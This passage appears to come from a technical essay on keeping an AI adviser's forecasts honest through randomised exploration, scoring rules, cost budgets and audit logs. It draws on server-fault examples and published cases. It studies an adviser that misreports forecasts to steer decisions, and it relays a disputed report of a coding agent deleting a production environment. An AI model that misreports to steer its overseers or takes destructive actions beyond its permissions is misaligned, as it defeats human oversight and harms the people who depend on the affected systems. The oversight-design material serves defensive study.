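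If only the first copy learns to lie, training is responding to the incentives as the theorems assume. If neither does, the overseer has no evidence that the scores keep the adviser honest. If both do, something in the training is probably undoing the weights, and the overseer should first check for GRPO's division and limits on update size.

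## Combine the methods for one stream of recommendations

The web services company can now draw up a budget for its 10,000 server faults a year. It wants 404 observations of each inferior response, enough to detect a 10-point error in any forecast. It restarts most servers anyway, so it doesn't need to test restarts deliberately. It budgets 10 units for each test wipe, twice the earlier figure, to pay for a more faithful copy of the server.

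| Plan | Total bill | Years at 1% each | Cost per year at 1% | Years at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take all three responses on live servers | 42,420 | 4.0 | 10,500 | 0.8 |
| Roll back and reroute live, wipe only copies | 6,060 | 4.0 | 1,500 | 0.8 |
| Roll back and reroute live, leave wiping out | 2,020 | 4.0 | 500 | 0.8 |
| Ask only for a recommendation | 0 | none | 0 | none |

The company loses the same total exploring at 5% as at 1%, but within ten months instead of four years. Exploring at 5% also cuts the largest reward for a wipe from 100 points to 20, which makes training steadier. With live wipes, though, the company would lose 42,420 units in those ten months, more than it would lose to the adviser's steering in a year.

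Leaving wiping out removes the incentive to forecast it honestly, but a company that only has to choose between these responses to ordinary faults doesn't need that forecast. Testing wipes on copies costs 4,040 units more, which is worthwhile only if the forecast could change some decision. In the payment system described earlier, wiping saved 25 units on each fault that the other responses rarely fixed, so the tests would recover their extra cost after about 160 such faults.

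A recommendation needs no exploration, and some teams already use AI recommendations without it. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigated a fault in under 14 minutes, wrote a diagnosis and recommended a next action. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do. This is enough to get a fault fixed, but nobody records how likely the engineer was to do something else, so the company couldn't use such decisions to score forecasts with inverse weights.

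A company that needs all four forecasts could start by rolling back 5% of live faults, rerouting 5% and restarting the server for the other 90%. It could also run test wipes for 5% of faults. After ten months it could cut the rates of rollbacks, rerouting and test wipes to 1% each, at a cost of 1,500 units a year. It shouldn't cut them to zero, because the adviser would lose its incentive to be honest.

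### When the figures are wrong

Each unit of error in a gap changes the bill by 404 units.

| What turns out to be true | All three live | Wipe only copies | Leave wiping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 42,420 | 6,060 | 2,020 |
| Wiping has a gap of 5, not 100 | 4,040 | 6,060 | 2,020 |
| Wiping has a gap of 1,000 | 406,020 | 6,060 | 2,020 |
| Rerouting has a gap of 20, not 4 | 48,884 | 12,524 | 8,484 |
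| The company needs 40 live wipes to check the copy | 42,420 | 10,060 | 2,020 |

Leaving out wiping always costs the least. The choice between live wipes and copies depends only on whether a wipe's gap is larger than the cost of a test, so even a bad guess rarely changes that choice. In the fourth row, rerouting now costs more than a 10-unit test, so the company should move rerouting to copies too, if it can.

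A biased copy does more damage than a wrong gap because it can make the tests worthless while they cost the same. Suppose again that wipes work 95% of the time on live servers but 80% on the copy, so the adviser does best to report 80%. In the payment system, where an unfixed fault costs 200 units, a wipe appears to cost 145 units instead of 115. The company therefore restarts the server at an expected cost of 140, as it would have without any tests. The forecast leads to the right choice only if it is above 82.5%, so the bias must be less than 12.5 points.

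The last row of the table includes a comparison with live servers, which adds 4,000 units to the cost. If the company wipes 40 live servers, the chance that at least 36 wipes work is 95% if the true success rate is 95%, but only 8% if it is 80%. Even with this comparison, using copies costs less than a quarter as much as trying all three responses on live servers.

Microsoft's engineers saw an extreme case of this bias in Narya, the service that handles predicted machine failures in Azure. Levy and colleagues report that a soft reboot, which restarts the host while preserving its virtual machines, had passed a few offline tests. When Narya used it on 51 live machines with a disk controller error, it failed every time because the machines failed some preliminary checks. The bias was so large that 51 attempts were enough to reveal it.

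### Estimate the gaps without the adviser

The company needs the gaps before it explores, but the easiest source, the adviser's own forecast table, may be distorted. If the adviser understates restarts and rollbacks to steer the company towards rerouting, the table implies gaps of 0 for rerouting, 2 for a restart, 3 for a rollback and 96 for a wipe. The company would then expect to lose 40,804 units by collecting 404 observations of each apparently inferior response, which is close to the true loss. But its budget would omit the 4 units that it loses on nearly every fault.

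The company can instead work out limits from its own cost figures. A response's chance of success is between 0 and 100%, so its expected cost must be between its cost when it works and its cost when it fails. If the company has restarted every server until now, it also knows that a restart costs 6 units on average.

| Response | Cost if it works | Cost if it fails | Gap compared with a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
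| Roll back | 3 | 23 | −3 to 17 |
| Reroute | 8 | 28 | 2 to 22 |
| Wipe and rebuild | 105 | 125 | 99 to 119 |

A negative gap would mean a rollback is better than a restart. At worst, the first three plans would cost 63,832, 19,796 and 15,756 units. The limits are enough to show that the company should test wipes on copies, because a live wipe has a gap of at least 99 and a test costs 10.

A small pilot would settle whether to test rerouting on copies. Twenty live reroutings cost at most 440 units. If 18 of them work, the gap averages about 4 units per rerouting. Even two standard errors higher, it is below 7, so live rerouting costs less than a 10-unit test.

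*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) develops limits of this kind for actions that never appear in a log, building on work by the economist Charles Manski. It narrows them by assuming that results change smoothly between similar cases. For example, wiping servers with disk faults may have worked 90% of the time. If the company assumes that the success rate for memory faults is within 15 points of that, it can put the cost of a wipe there between 105 and 110 units instead of up to 125, but this range may be wrong if the assumption is false.

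Past incidents can also supply an estimate for each case. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deoxys*, describe a Microsoft system that chooses between rebooting an unresponsive machine and moving its work elsewhere. They considered randomising these actions too expensive and disruptive, so they trained Deoxys entirely on old records. It estimates the gap, here the difference in downtime between the two actions, with a confidence interval. If the interval is wide and the estimate is close to zero, Deoxys uses the old rules. In production, average downtime was 53% lower than under those rules.

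The method assumes that the recorded diagnostic signals include everything that influenced both the old choice and the downtime. That is plausible at Microsoft, where written rules determined the action from those signals. It is much less plausible if engineers wiped servers on a hunch about the disk. A company could still use such an estimate to plan its budget, because exploration will correct it later.

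An overseer can learn what some alternatives would have led to without trying them. *Sayer* (2021) discusses an Azure service that waits between one and ten minutes before rebooting an unresponsive machine, in case it recovers by itself. A ten-minute wait also shows what would have happened with every shorter wait, so 404 ten-minute waits could give an overseer 404 observations of all ten wait times.

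### What exploration cost at Azure

Narya is a useful comparison for the company's budget because Levy and colleagues published its exploration rate and its losses. They found that it worked best with 10% exploration when it flagged fewer than 100 machines a day, and with 5% when it flagged more. In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by 26.2% compared with the old fixed rule. Always using the best response would have reduced them by 35.4%, so Narya fell short by 9.2 percentage points. Some of that shortfall came from experiments that split machines equally between responses until one was clearly better, so the minimum exploration rate accounted for less than the full 9.2 points.

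Customers had about 14% more interruptions than they would have had with the best responses. If the server company explores at 5% and wipes only copies, it adds 0.75 units to the 6 units of loss from a restart, an increase of 12.5%. Although the two percentages measure different kinds of loss, the company's plan seems to be within the range that a large cloud provider has accepted.

The continued exploration helped when conditions changed. At first, doing nothing about one kind of disk timeout seemed slightly better than moving the virtual machines to other hardware. In late March 2020, moving them became the better option. Because Narya was still trying both, it detected the change and switched, which saved between 3.7% and 13.9% compared with the two fixed policies.

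Levy and colleagues also give old observations less weight over time, so that they count for almost nothing after about three months. If the server company's evidence went out of date that fast, it would have to collect its 404 observations from only 2,500 faults. Each response would need a probability of 16%, and the exploration cost of 6,060 units would recur every three months. At 5%, the company would collect 125 observations every three months, enough to detect an error of about 18 points. At 1%, it would collect 25 and could detect only errors of about 44 points. A company whose systems change this often should accept a less precise check or pool similar faults.

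Narya learns from results and has no separate adviser that could gain by misreporting. Its record therefore shows how much is lost to exploration in practice, but not how well it keeps an adviser honest.

### Decisions made once, and decisions made millions of times

A company that moves all its data to a new supplier makes that decision once. It will see the outcome for one supplier at most, which is too little data to audit the forecasts or train a model. If it gives a bad supplier a 1% chance of being chosen, it also can't rely on many later decisions to average out the loss. It would do better to ask for a recommendation and reward the adviser with a share of the benefit.

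Another option is to score forecasts of something the company will observe for every supplier, such as a trial transfer of one small database. Wang and Pfeiffer propose such mechanisms, where experts forecast observable proxies for each action's consequences. The scores no longer depend on the decision, so the company can always pick the supplier that looks best. However, the scores reward honesty only about the trials, and the company has to judge how well the trials predict the full move. Evidence that the adviser is honest has to come from its record on other decisions.

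For irreversible actions, the company also needs to limit what an AI system can do. The Standard relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in December 2025, interrupting a customer system for 13 hours. Amazon disputes this account, blaming misconfigured access controls and saying that the disruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one region. If Amazon is right, the permissions needed fixing, and a scoring rule can't do that.

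In high-volume services, a bad choice may lose only a click. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) uses data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop that showed 1,374,327 visitors randomly chosen items over seven days. The click rates of the 80 items ranged from 0.12% to 0.78%. Forecasts of such low rates must be much more precise to be useful. Detecting an error of 0.1 percentage points for an item with a 0.5% click rate takes about 80,000 displays. But ZOZOTOWN could collect them in under five weeks, and showing that item instead of the best one would lose only about 220 clicks.

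More exploration may make no visible difference to results. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested how often the gaming platform Roblox should try a new thumbnail for a game. Compared with the existing system, an initial rate of 3% raised the share of displays that led to a substantial play session by 0.20%, and an initial rate of 10% raised it by 0.19%. New thumbnails won equally often at both rates. Roblox adopted the 10% rate, partly because game developers could see on their dashboards that it was trying their new images. Microsoft's news homepage used a rate of 33%, according to *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016).

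### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can check most of the scheme from its log. ZOZOTOWN's public data is an example of a usable log. Each entry records the time, the item shown, the true probability of showing it and whether the visitor clicked (*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, 2020). The server company should also log the full forecast table and the probabilities of the other responses.

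In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) used logged probabilities to estimate how much each row of titles on Netflix's homepage added to viewers' engagement, requiring at least 100 observations per row. The estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the effects measured by 11 experiments that had removed rows. In another case, one item's measured performance suddenly fell while similar items stayed steady, which led engineers to discover that the system was recording the item's successes wrongly.

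A quick way to test the log is to average the ratio of target to logged probability over all faults. The average should be close to 1 for any fixed target policy. If the target uses each of the four responses equally often, and engineers secretly cancel half the wipes so that those faults count as zero, the average falls to about 0.875. After 10,000 faults, that is three standard errors below 1.

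*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves that this test is useless if someone reconstructs the probabilities from the log. If the log contains 50 wipes in 10,000 faults, the reconstructed probability is 0.5%, so the frequencies match and the average weight is 1, even if engineers wiped only the hardest cases. In the paper's simulation, estimates based on reconstructed probabilities could favour the wrong action even with two million records. A reviewer should therefore insist on probabilities that the software saved before each draw.

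| Ask for | Records that must exist | Sign that the scheme has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The list of responses | A dated list, finished before the adviser reported | Someone removed a response after a bad forecast, or entered one twice |
| The source of each gap | Cost figures, past results and limits worked out without the adviser | Only the adviser's table supports a gap, or real losses exceed the upper limit |
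| The probability of every response | All the probabilities, saved with the forecast table before the draw | Frequencies don't match, the average weight is far from 1, or someone reconstructed the probabilities later |
| Proof that engineers followed the draw | The random number, the response carried out and every cancellation | Cancellations are more common when the forecast is low |
| The amount of evidence | A count for each response, with dates | Far fewer than 100 wipes or tests a year at 1%, or most of them from before a major system change |
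| Proof that the copies are faithful | Results from copies and live servers for the same kinds of fault | Success rates differ by more than the decision can tolerate |
| Reliable outcomes | The rule for counting a success, and later corrections | One response's success rate suddenly changes while similar ones stay steady |
| The reward used in training | The scoring code, including any caps or rescaling | The code caps the weights or divides rewards by their standard deviation |
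| Tests of the adviser | Paired forecasts for the same fault, one of which counted | Forecasts change when they can affect the decision |
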